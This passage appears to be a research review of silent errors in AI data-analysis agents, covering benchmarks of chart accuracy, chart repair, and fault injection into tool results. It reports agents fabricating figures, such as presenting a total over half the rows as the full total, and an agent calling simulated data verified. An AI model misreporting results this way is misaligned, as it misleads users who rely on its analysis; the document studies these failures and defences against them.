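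Necula's counts imply that 15 silent errors in each retry condition came from first attempts that ran normally and so never triggered a retry. Retries also seem to have helped less than the totals suggest. Both retry conditions had 23 more correct answers than metadata alone, a gain of 25.6 points, but only 14 and 10 of their correct answers came after a retry. The rest of the gain came from first attempts, which had the same information as in the metadata condition and happened to go better. Retries themselves added perhaps 11 to 16 points.

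Some apparent errors came from incomplete instructions. In a first version of the experiment, run a day earlier, the model wasn't told which label to use for entries in a ranking, or whether to give units as codes or in words. The scoring program therefore marked otherwise correct answers wrong when they didn't match the format it expected. Completing the instructions raised the score with diagnosed retries from 53.3% to 76.7%.

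The benchmark covers one model, with extended reasoning switched off, and 30 questions from seven datasets, so the exact rates would probably differ with other models, settings or questions. Every question named its dataset, so the benchmark doesn't measure errors from choosing the wrong one.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Another remedy is to run the agent several times and trust an answer that recurs. This works well if errors are independent. If each of five runs has a 30% chance of error, all five are wrong only $0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%$ of the time. But if the errors come from one misreading that every run shares, all five are wrong 30% of the time, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

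*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) studied this with agents that fix software bugs. Four models each attempted 50 tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, and 44% of the fixes passed the projects' tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its fixes failed.

In one task, Astropy, a library for astronomers, was converting a kind of data that it should have left alone. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept it and worked on a warning about it. GPT-5 misinterpreted the task in the same way, and each model failed all five of its runs.

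The failed fixes were similar but not identical. GPT-5's failed fixes for the same task had an average text overlap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.01 for fixes to different tasks. This is limited evidence of a shared misreading, because two fixes for one bug will usually share some text anyway. The pass rates are better evidence. On most tasks, either all five runs passed or none did. Claude passed all five on 27 tasks and submitted five failing fixes on 7, so about a fifth of its consistent results were wrong.

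Mehta also asked the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing any code, but this had little effect. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%.

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. In the factory study, 15 of the 30 silent errors were one mistake on one task. The agent paused two machines for an operator's break but didn't pause the operator, so its model counted the break as work and put the operator's busy time at 94% instead of 88%. Different AI models can also agree on a wrong answer. In an early test for CausalVerify, models from two companies both returned an estimate of 5.075 instead of 1.428. But if two runs give different totals for the same question, at least one of them is wrong.

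### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Models appear to differ in how often their code gives the right answer once it runs. In CausalVerify, the Claude Sonnet and Opus models were right 98.0% and 93.6% of the time in September 2026 when their code ran, while a Kimi model was right 22.2% of the time. In *Era by Eon* (September 2026), a benchmark of questions about company data, agents answered a question about conflicting amounts correctly in 7 of 36 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all six of its runs, and the other agents were right in one of 30.

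Scores on older benchmarks have also climbed steeply. On Spider 2.0-Snow, which tests database queries, the best score rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% by September 2026. But *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's published reference queries, so a score of 96.7% doesn't mean that 96.7% of the answers are right.

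Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, compared the mistakes of a stronger and a weaker model directly. Their 1,009 tasks place an agent among 980 files on average and leave it to find the ones it needs. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, answered 61.1% correctly in June 2026. In a common harness, GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% and Kimi-K2.6 scored 43.8%. The researchers then sorted 200 sampled failures by cause. The table gives each cause's share of failures and, in brackets, the share of all tasks this implies:

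| Cause of failure | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing files | 33.0% (13% of tasks) | 40.7% (23% of tasks) |
| Misread question or data | 16.5% (7% of tasks) | 12.0% (7% of tasks) |
| Wrong analysis in the code | 44.0% (18% of tasks) | 34.7% (20% of tasks) |
| Crash, timeout or similar | 6.5% (3% of tasks) | 12.6% (7% of tasks) |

GPT-5.5 was much better at finding files and avoiding crashes, but hardly better at writing the right analysis or understanding the question. With only 200 failures, these figures could easily be off by several points. Its remaining failures were also less likely to show up as crashes or timeouts. So a stronger model can make fewer silent errors even as they become a larger share of its failures.

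Results from Argo-Bench suggest that the newest models still have this problem. The benchmark simulates a food-delivery company with 235 database tables. In October 2026 the best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 59.5 points out of 100 and scored at least 95 on 34.8% of the tasks. That threshold is strict, so not all of the other 65.2% are silent errors, but Tomitsuka and colleagues report that models often analysed the wrong quantity or optimised the wrong objective. In one task the agent has to forecast a cost that depends on a minimum-pay rule, which it can work out from six of the tables. A program that repeats April's $1.44 million would run without errors but miss May's figure by $1.41 million.

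The strongest models can also fail the same question repeatedly. In one of the two agent programs in *Era by Eon*, Claude Fable 5.1 failed 6 of its 24 runs. It failed every run on two questions and none on the others.

How much a better model helps probably depends on whether the failure comes from a lack of ability or a lack of information. If the model has the relevant rows and misuses them, more ability should help. If the harness never gave it the file, code or definition that determines the answer, the model has to detect that something is missing and look for it. On the hardest CODA-BENCH tasks, telling GPT-5.5 which files to use raised its score from 44.5% to 68.9%.

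*SleuthBench* (September 2026) tests models on signals hidden in tables. With Python alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra 70.0% and Claude Fable 5 67.1%. With Python plus what the benchmark calls an Empirical Layer, Terra scored 84.3%, higher than any of the six models scored with Python alone.

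## Charts that look right but show the wrong data

When a program computes a wrong total and plots it, the plotting library draws the bar as neatly as it would draw the right one, with a fitted axis and aligned labels. The image shows the height of the bar but not the filter, join or average used to compute it, so most silent errors in the code would still produce a tidy chart.

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) shows the same bar chart drawn from four made-up datasets, each with higher average sales for Y than for X. In three of the datasets the difference is doubtful, because it could come from one extreme sale, a value that someone entered repeatedly, or having very few sales to average. The charts are identical because each shows only the two averages, so nobody could tell the datasets apart from the image.

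A chart is called a mirage when a quick reading supports a message that a closer look at the data or the analysis would undermine. A crash or a garbled plot doesn't count, because the reader can see that something went wrong.

### Three kinds of fault

A chart can be drawn correctly from the wrong values. In another made-up example from McNutt and colleagues, a case-sensitive filter selects products "A" and "B" but skips the rows where someone typed "a". B's bar is much taller than A's, but including the skipped rows would make A's taller. The equal bars in the revenue example have the same fault, because seaborn correctly drew averages when the manager had asked for totals.

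A chart can also mislead when its values are correct. In a dataset of country statistics, energy use rose 30% between 2000 and 2011, while life expectancy rose 4%. If a chart gives each line its own vertical axis and starts one axis at 55 instead of 0, the two lines appear to rise together.

Finally, a correctly calculated statistic can misdescribe the data. In the same country dataset, total energy use falls sharply in 2012, but average use per country rises sharply. The only countries with figures for that year are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than the rest. The total falls because most countries are missing, and the average rises because the missing countries use less energy.

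Each fault needs a different check. Finding wrong values requires comparing the chart with the source data. A misleading axis is visible in the image and in the code that sets it. Plotting the individual values or counting the records behind each point can reveal a misleading average.

A misleading design can also fool a model that looks at its own chart. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, built 800 pairs of charts, each with a faithful and a misleading version of the same data. They asked models the same question about both versions, with seven ordered answers. If $G$ is the right answer, $O$ the model's answer on the faithful chart and $M$ its answer on the misleading one, the pair contributes

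$$|M - G| - |O - G|$$

to the model's score. Flipping an axis upside down did the most damage. It moved GPT-4o's answers 1.97 steps further from the truth on average and Claude Haiku 4.5's 2.19 steps, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only 0.18. Having a model write out the chart's data and axis settings before answering cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over all eight kinds of misleading design from 0.099 to 0.024. These are older models, and a data-analysis agent has an advantage they lacked, because it can read the axis settings in its own code.

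### DeepChart: scoring the data behind the chart

In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) had models answer 25 questions with charts of data from Statistics Netherlands. The main difficulty was finding and processing the right data. A search program chose the table for each question, and its first choice was the intended one only 36% of the time, although most of its other choices held similar data.

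*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) measures how well models prepare a chart's data separately from how well they draw it. Its benchmark has 1,482 tasks based on scientific papers, company filings and market reports. One task asks for a chart of Amazon's cash conversion cycle, the time its money is tied up in inventory and unpaid bills, from 2016 to 2024. The model has to find figures in several annual reports, average them, calculate three intermediate ratios and combine those.

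Tang and colleagues divide the work into three stages. Given documents $C$ and a request $Q$, the model extracts source values, derives the values to plot, and then writes a program $P$ that draws the chart $G$:

$$D_{\text{src}} = \text{Extract}(C, Q)$$

$$D_{\text{der}} = \text{Reason}(D_{\text{src}}, Q)$$

$$(P, G) = \text{Visualise}(D_{\text{src}}, D_{\text{der}}, Q)$$

The model writes two programs. The first contains the source values, computes the derived values and saves both to a file. The model then receives that file and writes a second program that draws the chart. An evaluator can inspect the numbers in the file before they are plotted.

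The execution rate is the share of tasks that end with a chart. The source and derived data scores compare the numbers in the file with the correct ones. If $p$ is the share of the model's numbers that match a correct number and $r$ is the share of correct numbers that the model found, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

The visual score is the share of yes-or-no questions about the finished chart that get the answer "yes". A program that fails to draw a chart scores zero.

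In the multimodal part of the benchmark, models read market reports as page images, averaging 218 pages per task. Across eight models, 78.2% of the programs ran. The visual score averaged 0.447, while the data scores averaged 0.149 for source values and 0.276 for derived values. Missing charts scored zero, which explains part of the gap between the 78.2% run rate and the visual score. Dividing 0.447 by 0.782 suggests that the charts that did appear passed about 57% of their checks.

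Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example of the gap between how charts look and how accurate their data is. It drew a chart in 98.4% of these tasks and had a visual score of 0.743, but its data scores were 0.197 and 0.453. Tang and colleagues conclude that charts that look plausible often contain wrong data. That seems likely, but average scores are only indirect evidence for it. A more direct test would count the charts that pass every visual check and still plot wrong values.

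In one failed task, the model was asked to plot the top-ranked entries in a report but plotted the entries mentioned first. The resulting chart could be drawn without errors and still show the wrong entries.

Longer documents made the charted data worse but did not always make the programs fail. When Claude 4.5 Opus received only the relevant tables from company filings, 89.1% of its programs ran and its source score was 0.401. When it received the full filings, all 50 programs in the sample ran, but the source score fell to 0.173. The model may have failed to find the figures in hundreds of pages. The harness may also have removed them, since it kept only the beginning of any input that was too long.

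### Loose matching and a model as judge

Tang and colleagues match numbers to within 0.01% but ignore their labels. If a file swapped the revenues of North and South, both data scores would still be perfect. They chose this method because models organise their files in very different ways, and they describe the scores as approximate.

The visual questions catch only a few of these mix-ups. Each chart gets eight to thirteen questions, and two or three concern the data, such as whether one bar is taller than another. Under the instructions for writing them, the questions should avoid exact values, so a chart with every bar 10% too high could pass them all.

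The data scores can also be too harsh because missing values lower them, so an average of 0.149 doesn't mean that 85% of the plotted numbers were wrong. The reference for a market-report task contains 622 source values on average. A model that listed 100 of them, all correct, would have $p = 1$ and $r \approx 0.16$, for a score of about 0.28. This may be why the derived score is nearly twice the source score, even though the derived values come from the source values.

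Gemini 3 Pro wrote the visual questions and a small Qwen model answered them. On 180 charts, the Qwen model agreed with human reviewers on 94.1% of 2,339 answers. But its answers matched GPT-5.2's on only 77.3% of the questions about those charts, so GPT-5.2 must have disagreed with the humans on between 17% and 29% of them. Using a more capable judge could change the scores quite a bit. The human reviewers also checked only the answers, not whether the questions were good.

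Many of the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and Tang and colleagues ran models at low reasoning effort where they could set it. Current models would very probably score higher. The scores are therefore more useful as evidence that a chart can look right but show the wrong data than as an estimate of how often today's agents plot wrong numbers.

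### Changing only the drawing tool

Tang and colleagues also tested the drawing stage alone by giving four models the same prepared data and having them draw charts in either Python or HTML. Each cell below gives the Python result, then the HTML result. The last column divides the visual score by the share of programs that ran, to estimate the quality of the charts that appeared.

| Model | Programs that ran | Visual score | Score per chart drawn |
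|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5% → 98.3% | 0.521 → 0.573 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% → 93.1% | 0.474 → 0.559 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.5% → 85.4% | 0.453 → 0.379 | 0.56 → 0.44 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 62.0% → 62.3% | 0.401 → 0.357 | 0.65 → 0.57 |

Switching to HTML raised the two proprietary models' average visual score from 0.498 to 0.566 and lowered the two open-weight models' average from 0.427 to 0.368. The proprietary models gained because far more of their programs ran, but the score per chart drawn fell for all four models.

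Some of that drop could come from harder tasks, if HTML let GPT-5.2 draw charts that had crashed in Python. But those extra charts would explain the whole drop only if they failed about three-quarters of their checks. Kimi K2 Thinking drew almost the same number of charts in Python and HTML, and still did worse in HTML. The harness may also have contributed, because it took a screenshot of each web page in a fixed-size window, which could have cut off tall charts.

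When no language was specified, models chose Python in 1,591 of 1,600 trials. For the two proprietary models, that choice would lower the visual score somewhat even if the data were perfect.

### VisAudit: finding and repairing a flawed chart

An agent might catch some of these faults by reviewing its chart before showing it to the user. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones. A language model created the flawed charts by adding small, plausible mistakes to the plotting code of correct charts. The ten kinds of flaw include a wrong title, a missing legend, a changed value, two series with their data swapped, and an axis that cuts off part of the data. Most flawed charts contain two or three flaws.

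The agent receives the chart, its code, the source table and a written summary of what the chart should show. It can edit and run the code, look at the new image and decide when to stop. In one version of the test, the instructions describe the flaw. In another, they mention only that at least one thing is wrong. A third version also includes the correct charts, and the agent has to decide whether to change anything.

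Liu and colleagues score repairs by comparing properties of the figure, such as titles, labels and plotted values, with those of the original. The flaw changes some of these properties. The partial score is the share of the changed properties that the agent restored, and a full repair restores all of them. The researchers also check whether the agent left the other properties alone.

| Model | Full repair, flaw undisclosed | Full repair, flaw disclosed | Correct charts left alone |
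|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.4% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39.7% | 57.1% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36.8% | 56.7% | 32.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 63.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.7% | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 25.1% | 35.1% | 33.0% |

The best model fully repaired fewer than half of the charts when it had to find the flaws itself. Telling it what was wrong raised the rate by about 21 points, so much of the difficulty is in finding the flaws. Charts with a single flaw were easier, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fully repaired 60.5% of them without being told the flaw. Several of the models tested are small or light versions, so the strongest models available would probably do better.

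Every model fully repaired at least 80% of wrong titles, but changed values were harder to fix. When one plotted number differed from the source table and nobody told the agent, the models fixed between 37.5% and 65.0% of the charts. Each of these rates comes from only 40 charts. The typical table has just 13 rows, so the agent could have checked every number.

Qwen3-VL-235B left 72.0% of correct charts unchanged, the highest rate, and had the second-lowest repair rate. Making few edits can produce both results, since an agent that never edited anything would leave every correct chart unchanged and repair nothing.

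Unnecessary edits matter a great deal when most charts are already correct. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 charts and 100 of them have one flaw each. In the mixed version of the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash fully repaired 62.0% of the charts with one flaw and changed at least one measured property in 20.7% of the correct charts. At those rates, it would fully repair 62 of the flawed charts and alter about 186 of the 900 correct ones. Some of the alterations would be harmless, but a developer would want to know how many before running such a review on every chart.

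### What the reviewing agent needs to see

Liu and colleagues also removed one input at a time for two of the models. The table shows the share of charts that each model fully repaired without being told what the flaw was.

| Input removed | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| Source table | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| Plotting code | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Written summary | 13.1% | 9.4% |

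Without the code, an agent has to rebuild the chart from the image and the other inputs. Fewer than 1% of the charts from either model kept every property that was already correct. Without the summary, the agent has little evidence of which title, colours or chart type the author intended.

The source table made little difference, which is surprising for a test of whether charts match their data. One reason may be that only about four of the ten kinds of flaw concern the plotted data, while the rest concern titles, labels, colours and chart types. The plotting code and the summary also contain many of the table's numbers. The result therefore doesn't show that a reviewing agent can do without the data.

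The summary is probably more helpful than anything a real agent would have. The summaries have a median length of 285 words and describe the correct chart, while a user may type only "plot revenue by region". If the model writes its own summary from a faulty chart, it will probably repeat the fault. The two models' results without a summary may therefore reflect ordinary use better than their headline scores do.

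VisAudit also assumes that the source table is right. An agent could repair all 1,900 charts and still miss an error in the table from an earlier step, such as a join that counted some orders twice.

### EDAgent: testing a statistic against a plot

Plotting can also help an agent find errors if it designs a chart to challenge one of its own results. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets that have nearly identical averages and correlations but look very different when plotted. In one, a single distant point creates the whole correlation.

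*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents EDAgent, a system that checks for "summary-structure mismatch", the paper's term for a correct statistic that gives a misleading impression of the data. EDAgent first runs code to compute a statistic. A model then names something that could make the obvious interpretation too broad, such as an extreme value or a very small group, and requests a chart that would show it. After viewing the chart, the model keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the interpretation. EDAgent records the statistic, the reason for the chart, the feature it found and the final wording, so an analyst can follow each step.

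In a dataset of car sales, for example, EDAgent found a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales, which suggests that more powerful passenger cars sell somewhat worse. The scatter plot showed one car, the Dodge Viper, far from the rest, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that it might depend heavily on that car.

In another dataset, the average house price rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four, but a box plot showed a smaller difference between the medians. A few very expensive houses accounted for part of the gap between the averages, so EDAgent qualified the claim that houses with an extra bedroom are consistently more expensive.

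In the Viper example, removing one car and recomputing the correlation would take a line of code and show how much that car mattered. EDAgent can only recommend the calculation, because it moves in one direction, from statistics to charts to report, and can't go back to run more code.

Fu and colleagues tested EDAgent on 87 public datasets, and GPT-5.1 scored each report from 1 to 5 on six criteria. 93.1% of reports got the top mark for connecting statistics to charts, and 87.4% got it for factual accuracy and consistency with the charts. Only 52.9% got it for mentioning important problems in the data. EDAgent can examine one problem carefully and still miss another that it did not plot.

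These scores don't show that the check improves reports, because Fu and colleagues didn't run a comparison system, such as EDAgent without the check, on the same datasets. GPT-5.1 also writes the plotting code, interprets the charts and helps write the reports that it then scores. If it misreads a chart while writing, it could easily misread it again while scoring. It scored each report once, using only a sample of information about each dataset. Fu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the scores descriptive. The two worked examples are better evidence for the method, because a reader can check the reasoning.

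### What inspection after rendering adds

Some faults appear only when the library draws the chart. The same code can label a bar chart of five shops or 300, but with 300 the names may overlap into a black strip. The library uses the data, the fonts and the image size to calculate where text, legends and points go, so someone reading the code would have to do that calculation in their head to notice that a legend covers the tallest bar.

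In *Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (May 2026), Poličar, Pevcin and Zupan had a model draw charts, look at them and fix serious problems. After up to three rounds of correction, they still discarded 725 of 2,228 charts, about a third. The most common remaining problems were low contrast, overlapping points, unreadable axes and unclear legends. The same model drew and checked the charts, so it may have missed some faults and rejected some acceptable charts. A chart that passed the check could still show the wrong data.

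Some agents gain more than others from seeing their work. In *VisEditBench* (2026), a test of chart editing, an agent using GPT-4o passed 67.99% of tasks when it could refine its charts using feedback and 59.86% when it couldn't. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) found a smaller gain for a newer model. A GPT-6 Astra agent passed 85.6% of checks on the structure of its drawings when it could see them and 83.0% when it couldn't. A strong model can evidently predict much of an image from its code, but these were general drawings, and the checks may be a poor guide to problems such as overlapping labels on a crowded chart.

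A wrong filter or average is easier to find in the code than in the chart. In *VisInteract* (2026), an agent could ask a user questions about the request or show them a chart, and it did worse when it could only show charts. Comments on the chart couldn't resolve questions such as which rows to include.

An agent can learn more by changing something harmless and drawing the chart again. McNutt and colleagues adapted this approach from software testing, where programmers use it when they don't know the correct output. Let $v$ be the drawing process, $d$ the data and $\alpha$ a change that shouldn't matter, such as shuffling the rows. The two images should then match:

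$$v(\alpha(d)) = v(d)$$

When points on a chart cover others, the order of the rows decides which ones the reader sees. Making the bars slightly transparent can reveal similar overlap in a bar chart. A proper bar chart changes little, but if the program has drawn thousands of bars on top of each other, the hidden ones show through.

Another test checks whether a difference between bars depends on a few records. The program draws a random sample from the rows behind each bar, with some rows repeated and others left out, and then redraws the chart. Suppose X has ten sales of 15, while Y has nine sales of 10 and one of 110. The averages are 15 and 20, so Y's bar is taller. A random sample of ten rows from Y misses the large sale with probability

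$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

and Y's average then falls to 10. Y's bar would be the shorter one in about 35% of the redrawn charts, which would warn the agent not to report that Y usually sells more. The test needs no correct answer to compare with, but it samples only from the rows that reached the chart. If an earlier filter removed half of X's sales, every redrawn chart would be missing them too.

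## Whether wrong intermediate results are caught

An agent can still give a correct answer after a wrong intermediate result if something catches the error in time. In the revenue example, comparing the grouped totals with the file's total would have revealed the error. Researchers usually study this by fault injection, in which they make a tool return an error or a wrong value and see what the agent does next.

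A tool with an injected fault breaks its contract, so most of these experiments start from a component failure. They are still relevant to composition failures, because in both cases the model receives a plausible number and no error message. Composition failures are probably harder to catch in one respect, because an agent that reruns its own mistaken code will get the same wrong number, whereas a second call to a faulty service may return the right value.

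### The broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models a calculator that returned wrong answers. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7) and corrupted each correct result by changing a digit, shifting its magnitude or flipping its sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. Accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it.

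A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned before answering, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. When the models only had to accept or reject a result, with no warning and an even mix of right and wrong results, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly and GPT-4 92%. With a warning, the smaller models tended to reject correct results too.

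These models are long out of date, and wrong results are easier to catch in arithmetic, where a model can estimate that 120 × 131 should be somewhat above 10,000. It usually can't make such an estimate for the revenue of a company that it has only seen in an uploaded file.

### Loud and quiet faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system and a travel-booking service. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong once: the call timed out, the tool was missing, a parameter had a new name, or the tool returned a corrupted value of the right type. A corrupted number was off by 20% to 60%, and a corrupted list might be missing one item.

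Across 1,920 trials in October 2026, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when they got an error message and 58.8% of the time when they got a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. If those unrelated complaints were equally common in the faulty trials, the share $q$ of corrupted values that agents caught because of the corruption satisfies

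$$0.588 = 0.268 + (1 - 0.268)\,q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.44$. The same calculation gives 0.88 for error messages. So a wrong value alerted the agents somewhat less than half of the time.

Agents detected the three faults with error messages at almost the same rate, although each called for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of a result. *AgentCheck* (2026) found the same weakness in five other agents, all of which did worst on stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one test, the question was about India's current population, and a tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents gave the figure as current.

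*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covered eight kinds of failure in 16 domains and also found that the strongest influence was whether a tool signals its failure. It audited nine agent frameworks used in production and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

A model can also mistake an error message for content when another part of the system passes it along. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an incident in a working agent system where a logging bug saved an error page in a cache. The model read the page as news and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis". No detector flagged the error, and the user received the analysis as a routine digest.

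### Partial data and confident answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) reports a test much closer to data analysis. The agents had eight tools, including a file reader, a database, a command line and a calculator. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer, and injected nine types of fault. Four models produced 2,100 runs with injected faults. The researchers classed each final answer as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

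Between 6% and 26% of a model's runs ended in fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate and Llama-3.1-8B the highest, but the rate also depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
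| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows. The agent added up those rows correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was 48,750.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem, because in about a third of the partial-data runs the agent never made the targeted call or the fault changed nothing. If every fabrication came from the 223 runs where the data was actually incomplete, the rate in those runs would be 56%.

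To test whether the content of the reply mattered, the researchers changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of runs with a partial or malformed reply, the agent repeated the call at most once.

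Telling agents never to invent data lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect missing rows has no reason to apply the instruction. Kraishan saw a similar pattern after telling two Claude models to check every tool result. The models caught 60.6% of corrupted values without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% when they had only partial data. But in Kraishan's trials, models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Those ordinary models were also told to work step by step, so some reasoning may help a lot while more of it adds little. Kraishan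 also counted a fault as noticed only if the model mentioned it.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, which combined a stronger model with checks written in code. The code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main figures and recomputed totals from the retrieved rows. Overall, fabrication fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%. In most of those runs the monitor never acted, because it started working only after an error had appeared. Recomputing the total would not have helped in the revenue run, because the rows the agent received do add up to 32,000.

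### Noticing an error and recovering from it

The agents in those tests mostly used small or older models. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and chose 167 points where a value affected the outcome. Each model received the same history up to that point, followed by the correct value, a plausible wrong value or a visible failure, and then continued freely. A typical wrong value would be a profile that lists "blockchain" as the main interest of someone who mostly watches local football.

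The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% when there was a visible failure, and 28% to 40% when the value was silently wrong. They noticed the wrong value in 21% to 34% of runs. These detection rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it both identified the anomaly and tried to address it. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both measures but missed about two-thirds of the errors.

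Agents could have fixed every error in this benchmark by calling the original tool again, which would have returned the right value. They did so in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs. Among runs where the agent noticed the error, 65.5% succeeded if it called the tool again and 38.7% if it didn't. The call may not explain the whole difference, because the agents that call again may also be better at the rest of the task.

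Some agents recovered good evidence but still failed. One reconstructed the right timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the time period and picked the wrong comment.

Agents noticed 34.2% of shifted numbers but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. An agent can spot a wrong category only by comparing it with the rest of the history. This suggests that data-analysis agents may find it harder to notice the wrong column or definition of revenue than a wrong figure.

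Zhang and colleagues then had three of the models assess the reliability of each tool result before using it. All three detected more errors and called tools again more often, but success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

A long run often contains information that contradicts an earlier mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such information in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, when that error became visible, and whether anything in between contradicted it.

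In 68 of the 95 runs, there was evidence that an intermediate result was wrong. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 41, the agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, the agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection didn't lead to a full repair in any of the 95 runs. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but left the false belief uncorrected, and the same problem came back.

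The figure of seven out of 68 covers only failed runs, the only kind Wang and colleagues studied. It leaves out every run in which an agent noticed a mistake, fixed it and succeeded, so it is not a detection rate for agents in general. The annotator was a Claude model that could read the whole run with hindsight, and no human has checked its labels for consistency. The result does suggest that an independent check could often work with information already in the run. The annotator judged that a separate reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught 70 of the 95 errors, but nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer.

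### Warning the model or withholding the result

A check outside the model can collect new evidence itself. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built one for agents that query online databases (*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*). They found that 10 of 15 public research services ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count without reporting an error. One of those counts was 691 times too large.

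Their system, SilentGuard, tests a filtered count with two more queries. If $N(A)$ is the number of records that meet condition $A$, and $B$ is a further condition, a correct service should satisfy

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \lnot B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a shop has 1,000 orders from North, of which 300 were refunded. A correct service returns 300 refunded orders and 700 others, which add up to 1,000. If the service ignores the refund filter, it returns 1,000 for both queries. The sum is then 2,000, so the check fails.

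The researchers tried several responses to a failed check, using seven open-weight models and deliberately faulty services:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

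A warning alone hardly changed anything, even though the models often mentioned it in their answers. Allowing them to say that the count couldn't be determined helped much more, but the results varied from 0% to 59% wrong depending on the model. (Outcome Monitors, a published method that warns about results unlike those in normal runs, left 72.2% wrong.)

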